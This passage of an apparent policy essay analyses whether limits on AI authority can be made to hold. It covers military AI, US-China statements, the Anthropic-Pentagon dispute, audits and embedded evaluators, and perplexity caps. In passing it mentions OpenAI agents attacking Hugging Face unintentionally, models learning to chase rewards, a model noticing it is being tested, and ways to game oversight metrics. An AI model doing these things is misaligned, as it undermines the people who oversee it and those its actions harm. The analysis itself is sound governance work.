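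The landmine ban also shows how such a promise can fail. In 2025 Finland, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania began to withdraw from it, because Russia was fighting a war nearby and had never accepted the ban. They had kept their promise while they had little need for mines, but once they saw a serious risk of invasion, they decided they could not be the only side without them. If autonomous drones prove more useful than mines, a drone treaty that leaves out the strongest armies will give members near those armies even more reason to withdraw.

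### Why nuclear launch is different

Nuclear launch is the strongest candidate for a stable limit on military AI, because a state that broke the limit would gain little and put itself in great danger. In the Alder and Birch game, restraint is dominant when the danger *pD* exceeds both *a*, the gain from delegating alone, and *b*, the loss from restraining alone. Suppose a state would lose 100,000 units in a nuclear war, and letting AI launch the weapons added a 0.1% chance of starting one by mistake. Then *pD* is 100, and the state should delegate only if doing so would gain it more than 100 units or prevent a loss of more than 100.

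Such a large gain has no obvious source. An automatic launch might save a few minutes, but a country with missiles on hidden submarines does not need them, even if its rival automates, because it can retaliate the next day. The main exception is a state with few weapons, all in places an enemy could destroy. It may feel that it must launch at once or not at all. The Soviet Union feared losing its leaders in a first strike, so it built Perimeter, a system that could pass on the launch order without them. Former officers say a crew in a bunker still had to act.

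Drones and cyber operations have much less favourable payoffs. The table compares an actor's position in each field.

| | Nuclear launch | Attack drones | Cyber operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from acting without approval | A few minutes | Strikes that survive jamming | Attacks that move faster than human defenders |
| Cost of being the only one to restrain | Small, if some weapons would survive a first strike | More drones and soldiers lost, and perhaps ground | Slower attacks and slower defence |
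| Who suffers most from a mistake | Both states | People near the target | Often outsiders whose networks are connected |

A country losing a drone war is hurt every day by limiting its drones' autonomy, while most of the mistakes it avoids would have hurt others. The choice about drones is therefore closer to a prisoner's dilemma. In cyber operations, attackers can also hide their identity, which makes retaliation harder. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without anyone intending it, so a state could plausibly claim that a deliberate attack was an accident.

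### The Biden–Xi statement

At a meeting in Lima in November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House statement quoted in Reuters' *Biden, Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons* (2024). The official Chinese summary made the same point, the Honolulu Star-Advertiser reported. Two months earlier, at a summit in Seoul, China had declined to sign a non-binding declaration with similar wording (Fortune, 2024). China may have preferred to make the promise directly to the United States.

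Neither government gave up anything it wanted. Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said the agreement did not arise from concern that either country was about to hand control to AI, according to The Star's *Biden, Xi agree they won’t give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024). Before an earlier summit, a former White House official had told Breaking Defense that "even the craziest dictator can probably agree" on this. This is what Oye called harmony, but the statement could still be useful, because each government now has some assurance about the other and an official who later proposes automating a launch will have to explain why the country should break its word.

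The statement covers the decision to use nuclear weapons, but not the systems that inform it. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system indicated five incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more missiles. A leader today might have ten minutes to respond to a warning. If AI detects the attack, estimates how certain it is and lists the possible responses, the leader keeps the formal authority to launch but has very little time to question its output. Aghion and Tirole would expect much of the real authority to pass to the system or to whoever designed it. Human control is more secure when leaders do not have to decide so quickly, which is another reason to keep weapons that would survive a first strike.

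### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi may have gone further when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for advanced AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) also quotes a narrower version from Bessent: "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

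These would be very different limits. Requiring a human in every military decision would rule out the Phalanx's automatic mode, but requiring one only at the launch of each major operation would permit almost anything after a general had ordered the offensive, including thousands of drones choosing their own targets. "Involved" is also weaker than "in control", because a soldier who switches on a machine is involved in what it does without necessarily controlling it.

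Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks contains the agreement. In its account, China said only that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", which could also refer to civilian AI. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the agreement would work. On the same day, Trump said that the United States opposed global rules that might constrain AI (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)).

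An unwritten promise is easy to break, because each side can say that it remembers the conversation differently. The two governments have chances to write it down. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) says they will draw up an action plan for "strategic stability", and the presidents expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December. In September they also agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Such a channel could keep one side from mistaking the other's malfunction for an attack, but it does not limit what AI may do.

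Bessent said that human involvement had nothing to do with the two countries' competition over AI. That is nearly true for nuclear launch, but it is hard to believe for a war over Taiwan, where both sides would probably jam each other's drones from the first hour.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Governments also decide what happens to companies that restrain themselves. In 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Anthropic wanted to exclude the use of its model Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, while the Pentagon wanted to use it for any lawful purpose.

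The Pentagon said it had no interest in either use, so the dispute was mainly over whether a supplier could forbid them. Amodei wrote in February 2026 that autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, but that current AI was not reliable enough to run them.

When the talks failed at the end of that month, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced he was designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that could expose military systems to sabotage or spying. Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products. Losing the contract would hardly have hurt Anthropic, whose annual revenue was then running at about $14 billion. The designation was a more serious threat because it also affected other companies that used Claude in their work for the Pentagon.

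The government had made the designations under two laws, and Anthropic challenged them in two courts. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported that the ruling still stood in mid-November.

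The two rulings can both stand because they concern different laws, but the second makes voluntary limits harder to sustain. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. Any supplier that can enforce a limit on how a customer uses its AI has some influence of this kind. A general could also reasonably object to a contractor being able to switch off a weapon during a battle. A contractual ban that the supplier could enforce only in court would avoid most of that danger.

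OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Hegseth's decision. Altman said that it kept the same two principles, but the wording OpenAI published let the Pentagon use its models for all lawful purposes. It barred the models from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or department policy required human control. This adds little to the Pentagon's existing limits on itself, because Directive 3000.09 does not require a person to approve each strike and the department can rewrite it. xAI reportedly accepted any lawful use as well. The Information reported that Google signed a similar agreement for classified work in April, which included language against autonomous weapons without human oversight but gave Google no right to veto the military's lawful decisions.

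Anthropic's refusal therefore changed the Pentagon's supplier more than its capabilities. If four suppliers can do the job and each has an independent 50% chance of accepting the customer's terms, the chance that at least one accepts is about 94%. A powerful customer can also raise *b*, the loss from restraining alone, by punishing a supplier that refuses. Other suppliers see this and can adjust their terms before anyone threatens them.

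Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store that weekend, and employees of rival companies publicly supported Anthropic's position. This is some evidence for Amodei's claim that responsible conduct attracts customers and staff. But this support came from consumers and engineers, and a company that sold mainly to armies could not have counted on it.

Google had dropped a similar limit before any customer punished the company for it. In 2018, after thousands of employees protested against its work on Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage, Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons. Other contractors continued the project. In February 2025 Google removed the promise from its AI principles. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and his colleague James Manyika explained the change by citing global competition for AI leadership,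 and argued that democracies should lead AI development. The military market for Google's AI was small for most of the almost seven years the promise lasted.

### How a state could show restraint

A state that does hold back gains little unless its rivals believe it is doing so. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers an extreme case in which the United States may be about to build AI powerful enough to overwhelm any other country, and its rivals may attack first to prevent this. The paper asks how the United States could credibly promise not to use such AI to threaten another state's survival. That promise is more about how a government uses AI than how much AI decides alone, but any state that wants others to believe in its restraint faces the same difficulties.

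The restraint is meant to benefit the country that shows it. Suppose the rival would lose 20 in a preventive war and 100 if it were overwhelmed. If it waits, it loses 100 only if the United States is aggressive, so it should wait as long as it puts the chance of aggression below 20%. Persuading the rival to lower its estimate from 30% to 15% would prevent a war, even though the rival would still be far from trusting the United States. Patell and Guest make the same argument in general terms and stress that rivals would also doubt whether such an overwhelming advantage is possible.

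Promises alone won't persuade anyone, because an aggressive state would make them too. So the state has to give something up, and how it does so matters. In a simple example, an aggressive government would gain 50 by overwhelming its rival, and there are two ways to give up 10.

- **It spends 10 now, whatever happens later.** Once it has the advantage, it ends up with 40 if it attacks and −10 if it holds back. It still gains 50 by attacking, so the spending has changed nothing.
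- **It loses 10 only if it attacks.** It then gets 40 by attacking and 0 by holding back. Attacking still pays, but a penalty of 50 or more would remove the temptation.

This differs from ordinary military signalling. A country can show that it is willing to fight by spending heavily on mobilising troops, because a bluffer might not think the expense worthwhile. But an aggressive state that expects to dominate the world has a strong reason to spend money on a show of restraint, because it can then avoid the preventive war and attack later.

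It is hard to find a penalty large enough to hold a state to its promise. Voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to an enemy, particularly if the country gains from it, and other states can't do much to a country that no longer needs them. A financial penalty that looks huge today might seem trivial to a country whose economy AI had transformed. A rival may also trust the current president to keep the promise but not the next one.

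Patell and Guest suggest combining many weaker measures. The United States could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that describe how its AI models should behave, strengthen Congress's control over the use of force and give Congress more information about secret weapons programmes. It could also amend Directive 3000.09, although a sudden change might make rivals suspect the United States had discovered something new. None of these measures would stop a determined president, but each would add an obstacle.

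Patell and Guest's more speculative ideas would physically constrain the United States. It could keep many of its AI chips abroad and use them remotely, so that the host country could destroy them if the United States attacked. It could also build weapons that fire only in response to aggression, or systems that shut down its own military data centres if they detect an American first strike. Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to accept such measures today. Some of these measures would also transfer authority from people to machines. For example, a weapon would replace its commander in judging whether the country was under attack, and both sides would have reasons to try to fool it.

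### Does restraint invite exploitation?

The case against unilateral restraint is that it helps a rival that isn't arming out of fear. In a 1976 book, Jervis contrasted two ways an arms race can go wrong. If both states arm out of fear, threats make each more afraid, and restraint can calm them. But if one of them wants to expand, it takes restraint as a sign that the other is weak or unwilling to fight. A government often can't tell which kind of rival it faces, and it could lose territory if it mistakes an expansionist rival for a frightened one.

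A state loses more than a shop does if it wrongly trusts a rival to show restraint. In the earlier stag hunt, Alder had to be at least 71% sure that Birch would restrain itself before doing the same. If Alder stood to lose 50 instead of 10 by restraining alone, it would have to be 96% sure. Few governments have that much confidence in a rival's secret weapons programmes. Bessent made a version of this argument when he said that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American AI companies to keep their lead.

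A state can reduce the risk by building drones that can attack on their own while still requiring an operator's approval. If its rival drops the approval rule, the state can drop it too within days instead of years, so *b* is much smaller. But the rival sees only the capable drones and has to trust that the state follows the rule, which brings back the security dilemma.

Biological weapons are the clearest case of a great power showing restraint while its rival cheated. President Richard Nixon renounced them for the United States in 1969, before any treaty required it. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention that banned them, then secretly expanded its programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. Ken Alibek, a senior scientist in the programme, later said he had believed the Americans were cheating too.

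Yet the United States kept its limit on biological weapons for the rest of the Cold War and was probably no less safe. Biological weapons are slow and unpredictable, and American nuclear weapons already deterred a Soviet attack of any kind. A country that lets only people launch its nuclear weapons is in a similar position, because its deterrent still works if a rival automates its own launches. An army losing its drones to jamming can't use nuclear weapons to hold a village, so it has a much stronger reason to copy an enemy that lets drones attack without an operator.

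## Can outsiders tell when a limit has been broken?

An army or a company can respond to a rival's breach only if it notices the breach. Analysts can count missile silos in satellite images, and chip factories keep records of what they ship. AI authority is harder to measure because it depends on software permissions and the habits of the people who supervise. Birch can let its agents spend money by changing one line in a settings file, then change it back before an inspector arrives. It can also leave the settings alone but give its supervisor more decisions than she can review, so that she keeps signing approvals while the AI in effect makes the decisions.

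### What an inspector could look at

| Evidence | Who could check it | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Permission settings | The AI's supplier, or an auditor with a login | The company can change them after the audit, or run a second system that it never declared |
| Action logs | An auditor, or a cloud provider that keeps its own copy | A log records that somebody clicked "approve", but not whether they understood the request |
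| Approval and override rates | The supplier of the approval software, or an auditor | A reviewer may approve nearly everything out of carelessness, or because the agent is nearly always right |
| Time spent per approval | The same | A reviewer can leave a request open over lunch, and a trivial request needs only a second |
| Computing use | Cloud and electricity companies, or satellites for the largest sites | It indicates how much AI is running, but not who makes the decisions |

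Time records are useful mainly for showing that a supervisor can't have understood everything she approved. If a request takes ten minutes to understand and Alder's supervisor approved 200 of them in an eight-hour day, she can have understood at most 48. An auditor could work that out from payroll records and a count of approvals, without seeing any of the requests.

A more direct test is to plant bad requests, as Anthropic did with its Claude Code testers. Suppose a careful supervisor would refuse 80% of them, and one who approves requests by reflex would refuse 14%, about the rate among those testers. If an evaluator plants ten and counts anyone who refuses at least five as careful, the evaluator will misjudge either kind of supervisor less than 1% of the time. For the test to work, the supervisor must not know which week it is happening, and the company has to let an outsider put dangerous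 requests into its systems.

Auditors can use logs to detect a breach that happens often. If one decision in a thousand skipped a required approval, an auditor who checked 500 decisions at random would have a 39% chance of finding at least one such case, and checking 3,000 would raise the chance to 95%. But random checks will not find a secret project whose decisions never enter the log. Log audits are much better at catching the gradual erosion of a limit than a developer that has decided to cheat.

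Computing use might expose a large secret project, since it would need a lot of chips, but it is a poor guide to what the chips are producing. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on Anthropic's disclosures, most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Laws in California and New York start to treat a model as a frontier model at that threshold. A regulator who watched only for training runs above it would have missed some of the most capable models of the year.

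### RAND's three metrics

Even an honest company might struggle to say how much authority it has handed over to AI. *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, RAND, April 2026) proposes a way to measure it. The report uses social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn individual preferences into a decision. In this theory, a coalition is decisive if its members can settle a matter whenever they agree, whatever everyone else wants. A decisive coalition is minimal if removing any one member would end that power.

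Moon and Boudreaux track how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them. Suppose Alder's purchasing committee has five people and decides by majority, so any three of them form a minimal coalition. The table shows what happens when AI systems take over some of the seats, or when two people leave and nobody replaces them.

| Committee | Minimal coalitions | All human | Mixed | All AI |
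|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five people | 10 groups of three | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Three people, two AI systems | 10 groups of three | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| Two people, three AI systems | 10 groups of three | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| Three people | 3 groups of two | 3 | 0 | 0 |

With two AI systems on the committee, the three people can still decide by themselves, but only if they all agree. With three AI systems, the people can't decide anything without an AI system's vote. The number and size of the minimal coalitions are the same in both cases, so an auditor has to look at who is in them.

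Moon and Boudreaux call the loss of human seats "disenfranchisement" and the arrival of AI voters "AI enfranchisement." They add a third route, "agenda control," which is the influence Park described AI having when it lists the options for people. If an AI system picks two suppliers out of forty and five people vote on those two, an auditor who counts only the votes will see an entirely human decision and miss that the AI alone rejected the other 38.

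In the model's end state, a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. Moon and Boudreaux suggest monitoring how close an organisation is to that point, after which the loss of human control may be irreversible. But a firm whose founder decides everything already meets the literal definition, so this would measure how concentrated power is, not whether AI holds it.

Under these metrics, a supervisor who signs everything unread still counts as a member of a decisive coalition, so an auditor would have to combine them with something like the planted requests. Moon and Boudreaux also recommend checking whether an organisation could restore human decision-making, which is easier to test. For example, Alder could turn its agents off for a day and see whether its staff could still order stock.

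### Evaluators inside the companies

Most of this checking requires access inside the company. Amodei promised in September that embedded evaluators would be able to verify whether Anthropic keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its training process and its finished models. He cited banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's own staff.

Bank supervision is a somewhat discouraging precedent. In 2012 traders in London lost JPMorgan Chase about $6 billion, even though an American regulator had around 65 examiners stationed at the bank. AI evaluators also have less power than bank examiners, because they can mostly just report a broken promise, whereas the government can fine a bank.

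Anthropic was the first to begin. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started to receive employee-like access, and that it was also working with SecureBio and Accenture. The six METR staff have company computers, desks, and nearly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment team, according to 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026).

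EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto publication of METR's risk analysis but can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings. Anthropic says it keeps some information private because it could help malicious actors or could be commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training. Those are fair reasons, but a rival that suspected Anthropic of letting AI run its research would want to see the training details. The rival would have to trust METR's conclusion without seeing all the evidence, as readers of METR's October assessment already had to.

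OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. One is Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models secretly work against their developers. Six of its staff will spend four months inside OpenAI under "scoped rules of access", according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access Altman pledged in September.

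Apollo did secure the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. This right is valuable because if OpenAI kept Apollo away from some system, Apollo could tell the public that there was something it had not checked, and a rival could then decide how worried to be.

Outsiders used to test a model only when it was nearly ready for release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack, because that behaviour arose much earlier in development. It adds that many risks depend on the procedures and norms around a model, such as whether the company's monitors cover every place the model runs. An outsider can hardly learn about these procedures and norms without being inside the company.

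Apollo's pilot, however, examines whether models try to subvert their training or the controls on them, not how much the company lets them decide. A model that never tried to subvert either could still make nearly every research decision at OpenAI. METR's role at Anthropic is broader because it can include checking commitments. The 14-day wait before a new model works on its successors should be one of the easier commitments to check, since an evaluator could compare the date the model was finished with the date of its first entry in the research logs.

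Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators have too little access or too few resources, or if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions. Wider access and more staff would address the first two problems. The third is harder to fix because both companies invited their evaluators in, and neither has promised to stop when an evaluator objects.

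### OpenAI's proposal for common limits

A cap on a single number would be simpler to check than a company's working habits. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argued for limits based partly on such a number, the perplexity of a developer's models. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the essay on 22 November, during the autumn when OpenAI paused some of its training. The limits would apply to capability, not authority, but any limit that relies on measurement could run into the same problems.

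A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Log-perplexity is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so a lower score means better predictions. If the model gave 1/2 to one token and 1/8 to the next, the log-perplexity is (0.69 + 2.08)/2, or 1.39. The perplexity is e^1.39, or 4, which is the same as if the model had given equal probability to four tokens each time.

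The proposal uses a model's score after pretraining, which teaches it to predict text, but before reinforcement learning, which rewards it for succeeding at tasks such as solving problems and writing code. OpenAI tested 13 of its models on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of their training. The last column below converts some of the scores into the probability the model typically gave to the right token, assuming OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual.

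| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.76 | 47% |
| Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.73 | 48% |
| Window where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

Small changes in the score can matter a great deal. Pachocki writes that a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and admits not knowing which abilities will appear in the 0.68–0.70 window. Developers would therefore have to agree on a limit before they knew what models past it could do.

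They may not have long to agree. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that OpenAI's score had fallen by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since. At the faster rate, the score would fall from 0.73 to the top of the window in about two and a half months and to the bottom in about four. At the slower rate, it would have taken almost a year and a half to reach the top.

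In an essay, Pachocki proposed that developers commit to staying within a common limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a concrete milestone. One example was a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. Altman backed the idea the same day. But Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, points out that the essay does not specify where the first limit should be or when it should start.

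### Why one number is not enough

Companies' scores are hard to compare because each company tests on different private data. Anthropic's scores, published on 4 December, run from 0.313 for its first Claude model down to 0.225 for an unreleased one, but they do not show that its models are three times as good as OpenAI's.

AI companies also split text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic uses more tokens per word, which lowers its score per token. Suppose two models each give the right word a probability of 1/4. One treats the word as a single token and scores 1.39 per token. The other splits it into two tokens, gives each a probability of 1/2, and scores 0.69 per token. OpenAI staff replied that adjusting for this is not hard, and Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training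 perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could fairly easily make a shared test. This problem looks like the easiest to fix.

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, raises more serious problems. The main one is that pretraining scores leave out everything a model gains from reinforcement learning. Kaplan, who is Anthropic's chief science officer, also praised OpenAI for publishing its data. 机器之心 lists figures from Kaplan's post comparing OpenAI's scores with an index of general ability that Anthropic compiles from many tests.

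| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity | Ability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let through o3, which was the more capable model.

Kaplan also argues that a developer could make its score worse while giving up almost nothing. For example, it could change how it ends pretraining so that the model predicts text less well but is just as capable after reinforcement learning. Customers never see the score and would not mind. Larsen and colleagues give a cruder example, a model that never produces the letter Z. It could be very capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because it gives zero probability to a letter that does occur. They expect auditors to catch such tricks by reading the training code and data. It would be harder to judge a company that had switched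 to a new training method for good reasons and got a worse score as a side effect.

The third objection is that if a cap stopped developers from improving pretraining any further, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is riskier. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and a mistake in how one of them gives rewards can teach a model to chase scores instead of doing what people want. Kaplan's evidence includes four recent Claude models that went through the later stages of training together. Their misbehavior scores in an automated audit fell as the models got larger and better pretrained, from 3.19 for the smallest to 2.67 for the largest.

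That is weak evidence, as Kaplan partly concedes, because the largest model was also the most likely to notice that it was being tested. Anthropic and OpenAI also compete, and each might prefer a limit that suits its own strengths. But Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, also notes how much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 came from reinforcement learning, and a cap on one kind of training makes the other more attractive, whichever is safer.

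Larsen and colleagues would still welcome the cap as a standard that developers could improve later. They worry more that developers would keep discovering better training methods without using them, so a company that broke the limit could very quickly catch up to where it would have been without it. Its rivals would then have less time to notice and respond, and slow detection already made a single secret breach very tempting in the Alder and Birch game.

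### Moving to whatever nobody measures

Arms control ran into the same problem. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union froze their numbers of missile launchers, which satellites could count. The agreement did not limit warheads, so both countries fitted several to each missile, and their arsenals kept growing.

Companies would have many similar ways to get around limits on AI authority. If auditors count the actions a person approved, a company can have its agent bundle a hundred actions into one plan and ask for approval once. If auditors time the approvals, reviewers will learn to wait before they click. A rule limiting purchases would lead agents to sign up for subscriptions instead. This can happen without anyone intending to cheat, because managers under pressure look for savings that the rules allow.

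Kaplan's reply partly answers this question. A developer can worsen its model's perplexity without making its product worse, but it can lower its score on an index of useful abilities only by selling a worse product or by lying. Faking compliance with a good measure costs about as much as complying. For authority, the nearest equivalent may be the number of hours that qualified people spend reviewing. A firm could pay reviewers to sit idle, but it would still be paying the wages it had hoped to save. However, it would still gain speed by skipping the reviews, and speed is what a frontier developer wants most.

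Kaplan would keep perplexity as an early warning and add other measures, including how well models can evade monitoring, how much AI speeds up AI research, and how involved people remain in that research. The last of these comes closest to measuring AI authority.

### Could states check each other in time?

Two states checking each other's compliance would face all these difficulties, and they would have no shared government to send in auditors. Amodei puts coordination with authoritarian governments last among his three steps and warns that compliance would be hard to verify.

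Nuclear inspections suggest that checking compliance could be slow. New START, a treaty between the United States and Russia that ran until February 2026, allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year, with at least a day's notice. That was fast enough for missiles, which take years to build and are hard to hide quickly. But if Norland and Sudland agreed that a person must choose every drone's target, Sudland could install compliant software before an inspection and replace it afterward. Inspections would stop during a war, when the temptation to cheat would be greatest.

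Norland could look for signs on the battlefield instead. A drone that attacks after losing its signal may have chosen its own target, or its pilot may have chosen it just before the signal failed. Suppose Norland had a monthly check that caught 90% of breaches and wrongly flagged 5% of the months in which Sudland complied. If Sudland broke the limit in one month out of fifty, only about 27% of the alarms would be real. A state that answered every alarm by dropping its own limit would usually be punishing a rival that had complied.

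Closer inspection would expose secrets, some of which protect soldiers' lives. Anyone who reads a drone's targeting software learns what it fails to recognise, and so how to disguise a tank. Inspecting a country's nuclear launch procedures could reveal how long a launch takes and which officers an enemy would need to kill first. Inspecting a frontier AI developer would show a rival state how to train a better model, which may be worth more to that state than the agreement.

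Inspectors have found ways to check simpler objects without seeing secret details. Under New START, they could count the warheads on a missile while covers hid the design. A rough equivalent for software is to publish a fingerprint, a short code computed from a file. If anyone alters the file, the code changes. Sudland could use a fingerprint to prove that its approved targeting software was the same in June as in January, without showing anyone the software. But it could not use the fingerprint to prove that its drones in the field were running that software.

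A treaty might limit hardware, which takes longer to change than software. Inspectors could open a sample of drones and check that none had a computer powerful enough to choose targets without a pilot. Refitting a whole fleet after an inspection would take weeks or months. But a drone may need much the same computer to follow a target that a pilot has already chosen, so an army that wanted to prove its drones couldn't choose targets would also have to give up letting them follow targets, the delegation it finds most useful.

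## Which arrangements could make a limit hold?

An arrangement can make a limit on AI authority last by reducing what a defector gains, increasing what it loses, or exposing it sooner. It can also assure each actor that the others are complying, which matters most to actors that would keep to the limit if they trusted their rivals to do so.

The earlier example of a decisive gain shows how much the first three changes can achieve. Alder and Birch were frontier developers, and a secret breach gave Birch some chance of winning a prize of 200 outright. The table shows how high that chance had to be before cheating became Birch's better option.

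| Arrangement | Chance of winning at which cheating pays |
|---|---|
| As before, with Alder noticing after one round | 32% |
| Birch loses 50 if it cheats and fails to win | 42% |
| The prize is worth half as much | 48% |
| Both of these | 59% |
| As before, but Alder notices only after four rounds | 7% a round, or about one in four overall |

The fine deters Birch less than its size suggests because Birch pays it only if it fails. A government could reduce the prize by forbidding developers to use models they built in breach of the rules. The table omits assurance because Birch already expects Alder to comply, and that expectation is why Birch is tempted to defect.

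### Promises that take effect together

Alder may refuse to promise restraint because it fears being the only one to keep its word. It could instead make a conditional promise, which binds it only if Birch signs too. In the earlier stag hunt, each firm got 0 if both restrained, −10 if both delegated and −15 if it restrained alone. If Birch signs, both can get 0, and if it doesn't, Alder's promise never takes effect and Alder has lost nothing. Alder can therefore sign without first being 71% sure that Birch will restrain itself.

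Alder still has to believe that Birch will do what it signed. The game theorist Robert Aumann pointed out in 1990 that in games like this one, even a player who plans to defect wants the other to cooperate. If Birch delegates, it gets −2 when Alder restrains and −10 when Alder doesn't. Birch would therefore sign to encourage Alder to restrain, whether or not it planned to restrain itself, so its signature is weak evidence of what it will do.

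People seem to trust such signals more than Aumann's argument would justify. In *Communication in Coordination Games* (1992), Cooper, DeJong and colleagues had pairs play a stag hunt in the lab. The pairs almost never reached the better outcome when they couldn't communicate, but they reached it about nine times in ten when both could announce their plans first. They were playing for small sums, though, and a developer with its whole business at stake would want some way to check the other side's announcements.

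In a prisoner's dilemma, the conditional promise fails even if neither firm is suspicious. Both firms would sign, since 0 is better than −10, but each would then gain by breaking its word, because a firm that delegates alone gets 3. A penalty of more than 3 would stop them. Neither firm would accept such a penalty alone, because it would get −15 if the other delegated, but both would accept it in a contract that takes effect only when both have signed.

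An agreement among more than two parties needs a rule for how many must sign before it takes effect. If all six developers in a group must sign, any one of them can block the deal. If five are enough, each would prefer to stay out while the other five accept the limit. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, took effect only once at least 11 countries with two thirds of the world's consumption had joined. It also restricted trade in those chemicals with countries that stayed out, which made staying out less attractive. The 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests requires 44 named countries to ratify it. Several of them, including the United States and China, have not, so the treaty is still not in force.

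AI companies have made loose promises of this kind. OpenAI promised in its 2018 charter to "stop competing with and start assisting" any safety-conscious project with compatible values that came close to building AGI first. OpenAI would decide which projects qualified, and in December 2026 it was still competing. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) compares this with a 2023 open letter that asked every developer to stop large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed the letter, but no developer paused, since none could be confident that the others would follow.

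Anthropic's promise at least addresses that worry. But a credible pause also needs a trigger, a condition for ending it and someone to judge disputes, as Anthropic pointed out. It has not named any of these or said how many rivals would be enough.

### The antitrust obstacle

If several developers filled in those details together, they might break American antitrust law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Judges weigh most agreements between competitors case by case, under the rule of reason. But they usually condemn an agreement to limit output without hearing any justification, and a joint pause is, on its face, an agreement by rivals to stop developing products.

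The legal risk depends on how the developers arrange the pause. Felstead discusses a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Under this scheme, a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities stops work on it, and other developers stop work on similar models until the danger is under control.

| Version | What holds the developers to it | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
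| Each decides for itself | Public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Each signs a contract with the same auditor | The auditor's tests trigger the pauses | Easier to defend, but one firm's failed test still stops another firm's work |
| They sign a contract with each other | Their promises to one another | High |
| A law requires the pause | The state | Almost none |

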